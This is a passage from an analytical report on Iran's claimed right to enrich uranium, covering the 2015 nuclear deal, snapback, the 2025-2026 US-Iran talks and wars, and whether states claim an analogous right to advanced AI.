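Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally and to seek parliament's ratification by the eighth year. If inspectors suspected secret work at an undeclared site, they and Iran had 14 days to settle the matter. A Joint Commission of the eight parties then had seven days to recommend a solution, by five votes if necessary, and Iran had three more days to carry it out. The United States, the EU and the EU-3 held five votes, so Iran, Russia and China could not block a request. Critics objected that 24 days was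 long enough to clean a building. That worry is reasonable for explosives tests or computer work, but uranium leaves traces that are much harder to remove.

### Where the year came from

A rough calculation shows how the 2015 deal lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year.

The IAEA's yardstick for one bomb is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Each kilogram of 90% uranium takes 69 separative work units (SWU) to make from 3.67% feed, or 193 SWU from natural uranium. If Iran has plenty of 3.67% uranium, it needs 27.8 × 69, or about 1,920 SWU, for one bomb. An IR-1 centrifuge is commonly estimated to do about 0.9 SWU a year.

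The 300 kg cap changes this because 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride contains only 203 kg of uranium, enough to make 7.6 kg enriched to 90%. Iran would have to make the other 20.2 kg from natural uranium. The first portion takes 69 SWU per kilogram and the second takes 193, so the total is about 4,420 SWU.

| Centrifuges running | Stock of 3.67% uranium | Work needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, as in 2013 | Ample | 1,920 SWU | 2.6 months |
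| 10,000 | 300 kg cap | 4,420 SWU | 5.9 months |
| 5,060 | Ample | 1,920 SWU | 5.1 months |
| 5,060 | 300 kg cap | 4,420 SWU | 11.7 months |

Cutting the centrifuges or capping the uranium stock alone would have roughly doubled the time Iran needed to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, while doing both more than quadrupled it. The calculation leaves out the time Iran would need to rearrange its cascades and build the bomb, and it assumes that Iran has no hidden centrifuges in use.

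### What Iran kept

The 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz could do about 4,550 SWU a year, or 3% of what the Bushehr reactor needs, so they were almost useless for electricity. They mattered to Iran because they were Iranian and still enriching uranium, which let its negotiators say they had not given in to the old demand for a halt. Iran did not have to destroy its surplus centrifuges, which went into storage at Natanz under IAEA monitoring.

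Fordow was a larger concession by the six powers. Iran agreed to turn the plant into a physics and technology centre but kept 1,044 centrifuges there, most of them idle. Two cascades would spin without uranium until Iran and Russia converted them to make stable isotopes, which have medical and industrial uses. If Iran had broken the deal and used all 1,044 to enrich uranium, the 11.7 months would have fallen to just under ten. The six powers accepted this risk so that Iran would not have to close a plant it had built to survive bombing.

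The text also addresses the demand for equal treatment. The 2015 preamble refers to Iran's "right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes" and promises that the other parties will treat its programme like that of any other NPT member without nuclear weapons. The agreement presents the limits as part of Iran's own long-term enrichment plan. Inspectors had to make their requests with "due observance of the sovereign rights of Iran". Iran would be the owner and project manager even for the rebuilding of the Arak reactor, which the other powers wanted redesigned to make much less plutonium.

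In the preface to the 2015 agreement, the two sides state different expectations. Iran "envisions" that its enrichment will develop gradually into a commercial programme, while the E3/EU+3 "envision" that they will progressively gain confidence that Iran's programme is peaceful. A commercial programme would have needed many times more centrifuges than the deal allowed, so the parties had postponed much of the disagreement by ten to fifteen years.

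### Resolution 2231

On 20 July 2015 the Security Council unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, the full text of which is in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The Council agreed to end its seven earlier resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, including the demand to suspend enrichment, once the IAEA confirmed Iran's first steps. If the deal held, the Council would end its consideration of the issue on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect.

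Paragraph 27 is the most important for the claimed right. In it, the Council decides that the deal's provisions "should not be considered as setting precedents for any other State", for principles of international law, or for rights and obligations under the NPT. The deal has a similar clause as one of many political undertakings, but the Council made it a decision of its own.

Both sides had reasons to want this. The United States could tell Saudi Arabia, or any other country interested in centrifuges, that Iran was a special case. Iran could say that it had accepted the 3.67% limit only for a time, and that the limit had no bearing on what the treaty allows. Countries such as Brazil also had an interest, since nobody could cite the deal to demand that they accept the same inspections.

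In speeches after the vote, the United States and Iran repeated their argument of 2013. The American ambassador, Samantha Power, said the deal would remove two thirds of Iran's centrifuges and 98% of its enriched uranium. Iran's ambassador, Gholamali Khoshroo, said the Council was ending sanctions it had unjustly imposed on Iran for exercising its rights.

### Parliament's law of June 2015

Three weeks before the negotiators finished, Iran's parliament passed a law obliging the government to protect the nation's "nuclear rights and achievements". The vote was 213 to 10, with six abstentions. The law required the other side to lift all sanctions on the day Iran began carrying out its commitments. It barred inspectors from military sites, sensitive documents and scientists, and ruled out restrictions on nuclear research.

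Rouhani signed it on 12 July. The deal his government concluded two days later was hard to reconcile with it. Iran accepted limits on research for at least eight years. The EU kept some proliferation sanctions for up to eight years. The procedure for inspecting undeclared sites made no exception for military ones, though inspectors could not use it to interfere with military activities.

In October parliament replaced the June law with one that let the government carry out the deal. It had approved the red lines by more than twenty to one, but gave way on several of them within four months. The June law had still been useful to the negotiators, who could tell the Americans that parliament had limited what they could concede. It also left many decisions to the Supreme National Security Council, which let parliament back down once the leadership had decided. In December 2020, by contrast, parliament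 ordered specific amounts of enrichment, and Rouhani found that law much harder to get around.

### The main criticisms

Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, called the 2013 agreement a "historic mistake" because the leading powers had for the first time accepted enrichment in Iran, contrary to resolutions they had sponsored. He was right about what the powers had done. Kerry defended the agreement by arguing that the alternative, more sanctions, would not make Iran capitulate and that its programme would keep growing in the meantime. Wendy Sherman, the chief American negotiator, told journalists in Jerusalem in February 2014 that zero enrichment was "an unrealistic demand". MEMRI took this as confirmation that Iran had won recognition of its right, but Sherman could have thought the demand hopeless without believing that Iran was entitled to refuse it.

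The criticism is stronger politically than legally. The no-precedent clause stops Iran from citing the deal as legal proof of a right, but Iranian leaders could still remind a later American government that Washington had once agreed to let Iran keep centrifuges.

Other critics focused on the expiry dates. Iran could have begun installing better centrifuges after ten years, and Obama himself said in April 2015 that by the thirteenth year the time Iran needed to produce enough material for a bomb might have shrunk almost to zero. Defenders replied that the ban on weapons design had no end date and that the Additional Protocol would stay in force if Iran's parliament ratified it. They also argued that Iranians would accept temporary limits far more readily than permanent ones, which CISSM's later polling supports. Permanent limits might have been impossible to get. But the critics were right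 that the deal gave governments time, and that its value depended on how they used that time.

A third complaint was that the negotiators had left open whether Iran had a right to enrich, so the dispute would return whenever the deal ran into trouble. They had little choice, because the July 2012 meeting had broken down over this question and the two governments made progress only when they stopped trying to answer it. Both kept their legal positions, and in 2026 their diplomats were still arguing about Article IV.

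### Compliance and the American withdrawal

Iran kept to the main limits while the United States was in the deal. According to a UN report published by Iran Watch, Iran had no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges installed at Natanz, had not enriched uranium above 3.67%, and had not enriched uranium or kept nuclear material at Fordow. The exceptions came twice in 2016, when Iran's stock of heavy water, which the Arak reactor would use, went slightly over the 130 tonnes the deal allowed. Iran then shipped some abroad.

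Trump withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018. He argued that it let Iran keep enriching until it was on the brink of a bomb, and that it ignored Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region. These were objections to the terms Obama had accepted, so Iran could not have met them by complying. In the 2015 text, the American administration had agreed not to reimpose the nuclear sanctions, and Iran had stated that it would treat their return as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part".

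A year later Iran began to do so. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its stockpile and enrichment level. In November it resumed enrichment at Fordow, and in January 2020 it announced it would no longer observe any limit on centrifuges. Each time, it said it would reverse these steps if the other parties restored the promised benefits.

The deal had no penalty for a party that left while Iran was complying. Iran could complain to the Joint Commission, and if that failed, it could stop carrying out its commitments or go to the Security Council. Going to the Council was useless to Iran because it could only lead to the return of sanctions on Iran.

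### How snapback worked

The American negotiators had worried about the opposite case, in which Iran cheated and Russia or China vetoed new UN sanctions. Snapback solved this by having the Security Council vote on whether to keep the old sanctions lifted, so a veto would restore them.

1. A party that believes another is not meeting its commitments takes the matter to the Joint Commission, which has 15 days. Foreign ministers can have another 15, with an advisory panel working in parallel, and the commission then has up to five days to consider the panel's opinion.
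2. If the complaint remains unresolved, the complaining party can notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance".
3. The Council votes within 30 days on a resolution to *continue* the relief from sanctions.
4. If that resolution fails, the six resolutions passed between 2006 and 2010 apply again after the thirtieth day.

A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto continued sanctions relief, and no member could veto the sanctions' return. The whole process could take as little as 65 days.

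The Trump administration tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal. It argued that Resolution 2231 still listed the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, including Britain and France, and the Council did not act on the notification.

### September 2025

The EU-3's power to use snapback would lapse with the resolution on 18 October 2025. In July they offered to postpone that deadline if Iran returned to talks, let inspectors back in and accounted for its highly enriched uranium. On 28 August they triggered snapback by notifying the Council. By the IAEA's last estimate, Iran held nearly 50 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed.

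On 19 September four members voted to continue the relief and nine voted against, with two abstentions. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay and lost by the same margin. In the Western view, the old resolutions came back into force on 28 September, including their demand that Iran suspend enrichment.

Iran, Russia and China argue that the EU-3 had lost their rights under the deal, because they had failed to deliver the promised economic benefits and had kept sanctions that were due to end in October 2023. In 1971 the International Court of Justice stated the general principle behind this argument, that a party which does not fulfil its own obligations cannot keep the rights that come with them. The three countries add that the Europeans did not properly exhaust the dispute process. The EU-3 reply that they stayed in the deal, tried to preserve trade with Iran, and had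 opened the dispute process in January 2020.

The Europeans have the better case on the wording of Resolution 2231. It lets a participant start the procedure by notifying the Council that it "believes" there has been significant non-performance, and it does not require that participant to have kept its own commitments. Iran's argument is stronger on fairness, since the United States committed the first serious breach and the sanctions fell on Iran. No court has ruled on the dispute.

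On 18 October 2025 Iran declared that the deal and all its restrictions had ended. If snapback was valid, Resolution 2231 did not expire that day, because the Council had provided that its end date would not apply once the old sanctions returned. The Council had also provided that paragraph 27, its decision that the deal set no precedent, would survive their return. On the Western reading, that paragraph is still in force, and it supports Iran's objection to anyone who treats 3.67% as a limit in the NPT.

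## What happened when Iran was told to give up enrichment altogether?

Iran refused every time it was told to give up enrichment, usually making a counter-offer that fell well short of what the other side wanted. The EU-3 made the demand between 2003 and 2005, and the United States returned to it in 2018, 2025 and 2026. The agreements of 2013 and 2015 became possible only after Washington stopped insisting on zero enrichment.

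| Episode | Demand | Offered in return | Iran's answer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2005, EU-3 | No fuel-making, with a review after ten years | Reactor fuel, nuclear cooperation, trade | A temporary suspension, then limited enrichment under inspection | Conversion restarted in August 2005, enrichment in 2006 |
| 2018, United States | No enrichment, plus eleven other demands | An end to sanctions, diplomatic relations | Refusal | Iran broke the 2015 limits from 2019 |
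| 2025, United States | No enrichment in Iran | Sanctions relief, a share in a regional fuel consortium | Limits, and a consortium on Iranian soil | The June war |
| February 2026, United States | Three sites dismantled, all enriched uranium handed over, no expiry date | Sanctions relief, perhaps a little enrichment for a research reactor | A pause of some years, a very low cap, or a consortium in Iran | War from 28 February |
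| April to December 2026, United States | A suspension of 20 years, later perhaps 15, and removal of the uranium | An end to sanctions, a reconstruction plan of at least $300 billion | A suspension of up to five years, and dilution inside Iran | A memorandum in June, fighting again within weeks, then deadlock |

### The European offer of August 2005

Iran and the EU-3 disagreed about the 2003 suspension almost as soon as it began, because Iran went on making centrifuge parts. The Paris Agreement of November 2004 settled this by extending the suspension to parts and to uranium conversion. In return, the EU-3 accepted that the suspension was voluntary and not a legal obligation. The agreement also said that a long-term settlement would contain "objective guarantees" that Iran's programme was peaceful, but did not define them. The EU-3 thought Iran could provide them only by having no enrichment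 plant, while Iran thought limits and inspections could be enough.

In March 2005 Iran offered to start with about 3,000 centrifuges, keep to low enrichment, give up reprocessing and let inspectors stay at the plants permanently. It would also turn the enriched uranium into fuel rods immediately, so that anyone who wanted to enrich it further would first have to convert it back into gas. The EU-3 did not take up the offer. Peter Jenkins, then Britain's ambassador to the IAEA, wrote years later that they should have. They had reasons for caution at the time, because Iran had recently admitted to secret centrifuge tests and 3,000 centrifuges was about the capacity of Fordow, the plant whose discovery alarmed Western governments in 2009.

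The Europeans made their own offer on 5 August. Iran would commit to making no nuclear fuel and to staying in the NPT. In return, it would get access to the international fuel market, a reserve of fuel stored in a third country, and cooperation on trade and security. Iran called the offer an insult and restarted conversion at Isfahan three days later. It had already notified the IAEA of the restart on 1 August, so the offer was not the cause. The United States, the country Iran feared most, took no part in the bargaining. It had contributed only a promise to stop blocking Iran's application to the World Trade Organization and to consider sales of aircraft parts.

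### Why guaranteed fuel was not enough

Other governments improved the fuel offer several times. In late 2005 Russia proposed a joint company that would enrich Iran's uranium on Russian territory. Iran discussed the idea for months but wanted to keep some enrichment at home for research. In June 2006 the six powers offered a reserve of up to five years' fuel and help with modern reactors.

These offers would have protected Iran against a supplier that went bankrupt or had an accident. Iran was more worried about a political cut-off, and the governments offering the guarantee were the ones most likely to impose it. The reserve that the IAEA later set up in Kazakhstan has the same weakness from Iran's point of view. A country can draw on it only if the agency's board is not considering a safeguards issue concerning that country. This is a sensible rule for a fuel bank, but it would disqualify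 Iran in the kind of dispute it wants insurance against.

Iran already owned a share in a foreign enrichment plant, Eurodif, which had never produced any fuel for it. This was another reason Iranian leaders preferred to invite foreign partners to enrich uranium in Iran. Ahmadinejad told the UN General Assembly in September 2005 that foreign companies could become partners in Iran's enrichment program, and versions of this proposal have come back ever since.

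Iran's refusals do not rule out a weapons motive, since a government that wanted to keep the option of building a bomb would also have refused. But even a perfectly reliable supply of foreign fuel would have answered only the argument that Iran needed enrichment to be independent. An Iranian politician who accepted that supply would still have had to explain why the country had made sacrifices for something Russia was willing to sell.

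### The American list of 2018

When Mike Pompeo issued his demands in May 2018, he offered Iran a larger reward than the Europeans ever could: an end to sanctions, full diplomatic relations and support for modernising its economy. Rouhani asked who Pompeo was to decide for Iran, and in August Khamenei ruled out negotiations with Washington. The reward had little effect because the United States had just withdrawn from a deal that Iran was complying with. Joe Biden's administration tried to restore the 2015 limits and did not ask for zero enrichment, so that demand largely disappeared until Trump returned to office.

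### A consortium in two places

In March 2025 Trump wrote to Khamenei proposing talks and threatening force. Araghchi and Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, began meeting in April, with Oman mediating. Witkoff first said on television that Iran did not need to enrich beyond 3.67%, which implied it could continue at that level. A day later he wrote that Iran must eliminate its enrichment programme. In May he said the United States could not allow even 1% of an enrichment capability. Araghchi replied that Iran would accept a deal that ruled out nuclear weapons, but not one that ruled out enrichment.

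At the end of May, Witkoff sent Iran a written proposal. According to press reports, Iran and its Arab neighbours would form a consortium to make fuel for the region's reactors, and Iran could enrich at low levels until the consortium's plant was ready. Trump then announced that he would allow no enrichment at all. Khamenei rejected the proposal on 4 June.

Iran had no objection to a consortium, but it wanted the plant in Iran. Washington wanted the consortium to supply Iran with fuel so that it would not have centrifuges, while Iran wanted its neighbours to endorse the centrifuges it already had. A joint company could have achieved one of these aims but hardly both, and the interim arrangement only postponed the question of where the plant would be.

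Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the next round of talks. The United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later. In July Araghchi told Fox News that enrichment had stopped because the damage was severe, but that Iran could not give it up because it was now "a question of national pride".

### The offers of February 2026

Talks resumed early in 2026, after Iran had killed large numbers of protesters and while American forces were gathering in the region. The two governments did not agree on what they were discussing. JINSA's *Iran Nuclear Talks Update* (2026) reports that on 15 February Iranian deputy foreign minister Majid Takht-Ravanchi said zero enrichment was no longer on the table. Eleven days later, OPB's *US and Iran hold another round of indirect nuclear talks* (2026) reported that Trump still wanted a complete halt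 to enrichment.

Iran Watch's *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* reports that at Geneva the United States wanted Iran to dismantle Fordow, Isfahan and Natanz, hand over its enriched uranium to the United States, and accept terms that never expired. Iran rejected all of these demands. It proposed capping enrichment at 1.5%, pausing it for some years, or forming an Arab-Iranian consortium based in Iran. US officials said they might consider allowing a small amount of enrichment for the Tehran research reactor.

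On 27 February Oman's foreign minister, Badr Albusaidi, told CBS News that a deal was within reach, see.mv reported. He said Iran had agreed to "zero stockpiling", meaning it would keep no reserve of enriched uranium and would dilute its existing stock and turn it into fuel. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next morning.

Observers disagree about whether this was a missed opportunity. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* argues that Witkoff lacked the technical knowledge to judge the offer and misdescribed Iran's positions, which probably persuaded Trump that Iran was not serious. The association had not seen the proposal and relied on officials' descriptions, in which Iran would resume enrichment after several years to fuel planned research reactors. FDD's *Negotiations Between U.S. and Iran Fail To Yield Conclusive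 Result* (2026), from a think tank critical of Tehran, reports that the American envoys left "disappointed" and that the talks did not cover Iran's missiles or allied militias. Albusaidi, as mediator, had an interest in saving the talks. Still, an offer to keep no stockpile went beyond the 2015 deal, which had allowed 300 kg.

### From a permanent ban to a number of years

The war killed Ali Khamenei on its first day and thousands of other people in the following weeks. Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) reports that Iran rejected a 15-point American peace plan on 6 April and answered with ten points of its own, and that a two-week ceasefire began on 8 April. Vice President JD Vance and Qalibaf then met in Islamabad, in the most senior talks between the two countries since 1979.

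Shahid, Hafezi and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the Islamabad talks from 11 sources in *Exclusive-US, Iran leave door open to dialogue after tense Islamabad talks*. Officially, the United States wanted an end to all enrichment, and Iran wanted recognition of its right to enrich. One person involved thought the two sides were "80% there" before they ran into decisions that nobody in the room could make.

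The negotiators had moved some way from their official positions. Axios' *U.S. asked Iran to freeze uranium enrichment for 20 years, sources say* (2026) reports that the Americans proposed a 20-year moratorium and Iran countered with a single-digit number of years. Sanger and Pager point out in *US proposes 20-year ban on Iran’s nuclear enrichment* that a suspension would let Iran say it had not permanently given up its right. Iran offered up to five years, much as it had in February. Robert Malley, who had negotiated for Obama and Biden, thought even a few years without enrichment would be better than what the 2015 deal had achieved.

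The gap between five years and 20 was wider than it looks, because Iran's main plants were already out of action. In a suspension, Iran gives up only the years in which it could otherwise have enriched. If rebuilding took three years, Iran would give up two years of enrichment under a five-year suspension and 17 under a 20-year one. Nobody outside Iran knows how long rebuilding would take, but the longer it takes, the less enrichment Iran was offering to give up.

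In Islamabad, Vance presented the dispute as one about capability. He wanted Iran to promise not to seek a weapon or "the tools that would enable them to quickly achieve a nuclear weapon" (Al-Monitor, 2026). Iran has been willing for decades to promise not to seek a weapon, but a promise not to seek the tools would cover its centrifuges.

### The June memorandum

The memorandum that Trump and Pezeshkian signed on 17 June put off the question of enrichment. In the text published by NPR (*Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement*, 2026), Iran reaffirms that it will not procure or develop nuclear weapons, and the two governments agree "to discuss the issue of enrichment" as part of a final deal. Iran got less than it had in the interim agreement of 2013, which promised that a final deal would include an enrichment programme, but the United States got no promise that enrichment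 would end.

On other matters, the terms were generous to Iran. The United States promised to waive sanctions on Iranian oil immediately, to end all sanctions on an agreed schedule under a final deal, and to help develop a reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion. During the talks, Iran would keep its nuclear programme as it was, and the United States would impose no new sanctions.

Another paragraph of the text that an American official read to reporters, published in Axios' *READ* (2026), made negotiations on the final deal conditional on other steps. These included an end to the fighting, the lifting of the American naval blockade and safe passage for ships through the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had closed during the war. The steps also had to continue during the talks, so a dispute about shipping could stop the negotiations about uranium.

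Within ten days, the United States had blamed Iran for drone attacks on ships in the strait and, on 26 June, struck back. The teams still met in Doha a few days later. According to American officials cited in The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran nuclear deal reportedly saw progress before recent strikes*, diplomats were narrowing down four nuclear issues. But Davenport (2026), in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, notes that Iran's foreign ministry described the nuclear discussion in Switzerland as a statement of American positions, without details.

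On 8 July, after further attacks on shipping and heavy American strikes, Trump declared the ceasefire "over". ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) identifies control of the strait as the main sticking point. On 18 July, Iran said it had stopped carrying out the memorandum. The deadline for a final agreement passed on 17 August, and within a week Washington announced new sanctions.

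In October Vance asked for something "meaningful" on Iran's enrichment capacity. It was unclear whether he had dropped the demand for zero enrichment or was describing a first step, according to Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026). He also wrote to Rezaei proposing direct talks. Rezaei called the letter a sign of Iranian strength, and Araghchi saw no need for a meeting yet. On 12 November, after Republican midterm losses that Vance blamed on the war, Trump said the United States did not need a deal and told Vance to focus on crime in American cities, according to the Arms Control Association.

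By 21 November, mediators were warning that they could not rule out renewed fighting (webindia123, *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict*, 2026). In an interview published on 6 December, Araghchi said that Washington could regain Iran's trust by meeting its seven demands, or by taking smaller steps that would allow technical talks about them (Xinhua, *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026).

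### Should the uranium leave Iran?

The November deadlock was at least as much about the existing stockpile as about future enrichment. The memorandum required that enriched uranium, at a minimum, be diluted inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Davenport reports that Trump still seemed to want the diluted material shipped abroad, while Iran wanted to keep it. Netanyahu's office said in June that Trump had promised him the uranium would be removed, according to AFP. Iran's state news agency replied that removal was not under discussion.

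For a rough estimate of what each solution would achieve, suppose Iran had a hidden plant with 1,000 of its basic centrifuges and wanted enough uranium for one bomb, 27.8 kg enriched to 90%. The centrifuges would together do about 900 separative work units a year.

| Richest uranium left in Iran | Work needed for one bomb | Time in the hidden plant |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, as now | 125 SWU | 7 weeks |
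| 3.67%, after dilution | 1,920 SWU | 2 years |
| Natural uranium, after removal | 5,370 SWU | 6 years |

Dilution multiplies the time by about 15, and removing all the enriched uranium roughly triples it again. Faster centrifuges would shorten all these times by the same proportion. Based on these numbers, dilution is a considerable concession, but the American preference for removal is also reasonable, particularly because inspectors have not been able to check the uranium since June 2025. Neither measure would help if Iran had hidden part of the stockpile first.

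Iran has agreed to export enriched uranium before. Under the 2015 deal it shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. In May 2025 Reuters quoted Iranian sources saying that Tehran might send some of its highly enriched uranium abroad and pause enrichment for a year if Washington released frozen funds and recognised its right to enrich. Iran's foreign ministry denied this. Since the attacks, Iranian officials have refused export outright, as Rezaei did in November, days after meeting Vladimir Putin in Moscow. The claimed right did not change between 2015 and 2026, so it cannot explain why Iran now refuses export. A better explanation is that the uranium became more valuable to Iran. With its plants damaged, Iran has little else in the nuclear programme to bargain with, and the material may also make an enemy hesitate.

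### What Iran would bargain over

Across these talks, Iran has been flexible about the level and amount of enrichment and the length of a pause. It has refused to end enrichment permanently, destroy its main sites, or accept any arrangement that put all the centrifuges in another country.

Iran's most revealing offer was to cap enrichment at 1.5%. Making 1 kg of weapons-grade uranium takes 124 SWU from 1.5% material, compared with 69 from 3.67% material, so the lower cap would have left almost two thirds of the work still to do instead of about one third. But 1.5% is too low for Bushehr, which uses 4.5% fuel, and far too low for the Tehran research reactor. Iran was offering to run centrifuges that would make nothing its reactors could use. As with the centrifuges it kept in 2015, it evidently cared more about keeping them running than about what they produced.

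### Why the talks are stuck

Iran's claim to a right to enrich explains why it rejected the European offer in 2005 and the American offers of 2025 and February 2026, all of which would have ended enrichment in Iran permanently or for as long as other governments chose. The claim explains less of what has happened since April, because a suspension leaves the right intact and Iran was willing to suspend. The CISSM polling on permanent and temporary limits suggests that Iranian politicians could have defended a suspension at home.

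Distrust fits the later talks better. Shahid and colleagues report that when the discussion in Islamabad turned to guarantees, Araghchi asked how Iran could trust people who had promised in Geneva not to attack while diplomacy continued. Qalibaf also blamed a lack of trust for the failure, and RTÉ found this hard to dispute because Iran had come under attack during negotiations in both 2025 and 2026. A government that expects the other side to break its word will prefer concessions it can take back, and Iran's offers in 2026 closely follow this pattern. Iran can end a suspension or enrich diluted uranium again, but it cannot easily recover uranium sent to the United States or rebuild a plant inside a mountain.

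Americans also have reasons to distrust Iran, starting with its secret nuclear plants. One American told Reuters that Iranians were adept at delaying tactics. The same reversibility reassures Tehran and worries Washington, so the two governments could fail to reach a deal even if both sincerely wanted one.

Iran's insecurity after the attacks is harder to separate from distrust. If its leaders mainly feared another attack, they should have cared most about guarantees against one and been reluctant to give up the uranium without them. In April they did ask for a permanent ceasefire and assurances of no further strikes. But the memorandum contained a mutual promise not to use force and still broke down over ships. Iran's wish to control the strait, and perhaps to earn money from it, has little to do with enrichment.

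Many Iranians believe that no nuclear concession would satisfy Washington or Israel, and some evidence supports them. Netanyahu has said that Iran must give up its entire nuclear programme, and after the draft accord in June his office also demanded that Iran dismantle its missile infrastructure. The United States has variously demanded a 3.67% cap, no enrichment at all and a suspension of 15 or 20 years, so it is hard for Iran to know what it would be accepting. But Trump also signed a memorandum that gave Iran large economic benefits and left the question of enrichment open, which suggests that he was not seeking only capitulation. By November he seemed more indifferent to a deal than hostile to it.

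Distrust seems to explain the most about the talks since April, while the claimed right to enrich seems to have limited what Iran's negotiators could sign. If so, American recognition of that right would help less than it would have in 2012, and a guarantee that held even if the White House changed its mind would help more. Nobody has yet designed such a guarantee. The memorandum called for a binding Security Council resolution to endorse the final deal, but the Council had also endorsed the 2015 deal, and the United States still withdrew from it in 2018.

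### Did force achieve what talks did not?

Supporters of the attacks can point out that, as far as anyone outside can tell, Iran has enriched no uranium since June 2025, whereas two decades of offers and sanctions never produced a lasting halt. Iran also lost its main plants and, in 2026, the leader who had directed the programme for most of its history. Its offers seem to have grown too, from a reported one-year pause in May 2025 to one of up to five years the following February. Trump said in November that he would bomb Iran again because "long term, it's the only answer". On this view, a country that rebuilds can be bombed again, and each attack sets its programme back by years.

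The offers are weaker evidence than they appear. A government gives up less by pausing enrichment when its plants do not work. The 2026 war, unlike the 2025 war, also brought no clear improvement in Iran's offers. Before it, Iran was offering to dilute its uranium at home and stop enriching for several years, and in April and June it was offering much the same. Meanwhile, the United States had gone from seeking terms with no expiry date to accepting a suspension, and from insisting that the uranium be removed to accepting dilution as a minimum. Iran may have made its February offers only because an American fleet was assembling nearby, as a defender of the war could argue, but that would support threatening force more than using it.

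The attacks also probably failed to destroy most of the uranium enriched to 60%, which matters most for building a bomb quickly, and inspectors have since lost track of it. Bombing can set back enrichment at a known plant, but it makes a secret plant more attractive and harder to find.

Iranian officials claim the right to enrich uranium as firmly as they did before the attacks, and they can now count the dead among the sacrifices Iran has made for it. The Reform Front's proposal of August 2025 shows that some Iranians drew the opposite lesson and wanted to trade enrichment away while Iran could still get something in return. Their case was reasonable, but after the attack of February 2026 they would have had to explain why Iran should make concessions to a government that had bombed it twice during negotiations.

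## Do states already claim a right to advanced AI?

Some states claim a right to advanced AI, but in milder terms than Iran uses about enrichment. China has proposed that all countries should have an equal right to develop AI, while developing countries mostly ask for access to it and help catching up. A claimed right to build the most capable systems at home would be closest to Iran's position, but it is the hardest to find in official texts.

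### Asking for a share of the benefits

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI capacity, sponsored by China and supported by the United States. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* describes it as "urging wealthy developed nations to close the widening gap" with poorer ones. The resolution is a recommendation and does not oblige any government to share models or chips.

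The Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that often issues statements jointly with China, made a similar appeal in September 2025, when the UN launched a dialogue on AI governance. It complained that "access and benefits remain highly uneven", and elsewhere it has asked for international frameworks that "ensure equitable access". Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) used almost the same words in a July 2026 statement at the UN, warning that "without equitable access" AI could widen existing inequalities. The governments that signed the final statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025 also made wider access a priority without calling it a right.

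Nobody has forbidden these governments to build AI, but most of them lack the means, so they ask for help. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count in which only 39 countries host public cloud computing centres, and only 30 of those offer the specialised chips that AI needs. It also cites an estimate that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI computing performance and China about 15%. A right to develop frontier AI would be of little immediate use to a country without suitable chips.

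In the legal terms used for the NPT, these countries already have the liberty to develop AI and want a claim to assistance from others, whereas Iran is mainly defending its liberty to enrich uranium.

Iranian diplomats sometimes use the word "right" about digital technology. Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs did so when it suggested research topics to the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank for developing countries. It warned against "digital colonialism" and asked that nations "retain the right to govern, protect, and benefit from their own data". This is a claim about data, and a government could fully exercise that right without training a large model.

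### China's "equal rights"

The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and announced by President Xi Jinping on 18 October 2023, has the stronger wording. It states that every country, whatever its size or political system, "should have equal rights to develop and use AI". China also opposed "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI".

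The first of these sentences covers developing AI as well as using it, so access to someone else's chatbot would not satisfy it. But by saying "should have", China was proposing a principle for other governments to accept, whereas Iran maintains that it already holds a right and that others are violating it.

In the document where it made this claim, China also called for testing AI systems according to their level of risk and keeping AI under human control, and it supported UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI. It objects to unequal treatment and asks for "equal rules" as well as equal rights. A government can hold that position and accept quite strict limits, provided they apply to its rivals too.

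In July 2025, China's Deputy Foreign Minister still described the initiative as "a blueprint and direction for global AI governance" (Ma 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). That month, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China 2025) called AI "an international public good", which suggests that AI should be shared but gives no state a right to it.

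The leaders of BRICS, a group that includes China, Russia and, since 2024, Iran, issued their own statement on AI in July 2025. They stressed national sovereignty and development and called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance.

### Replies to the American limits on chips

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules on 17 October 2023, the day before Xi announced his initiative. China does not name the United States in the initiative, but its objection to "disrupting the global AI supply chain through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" describes the American policy as China sees it. The G77 also rejects unilateral coercive measures, saying they "restrict access to technology", although its complaint covers sanctions of every kind.

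In December 2022 China complained to the World Trade Organization that US limits on chip exports broke international trade rules. The United States replied that national security was not a matter for the organization to judge. A ruling for China would show that Washington may not discriminate among customers in this way, but it would not establish a right to AI.

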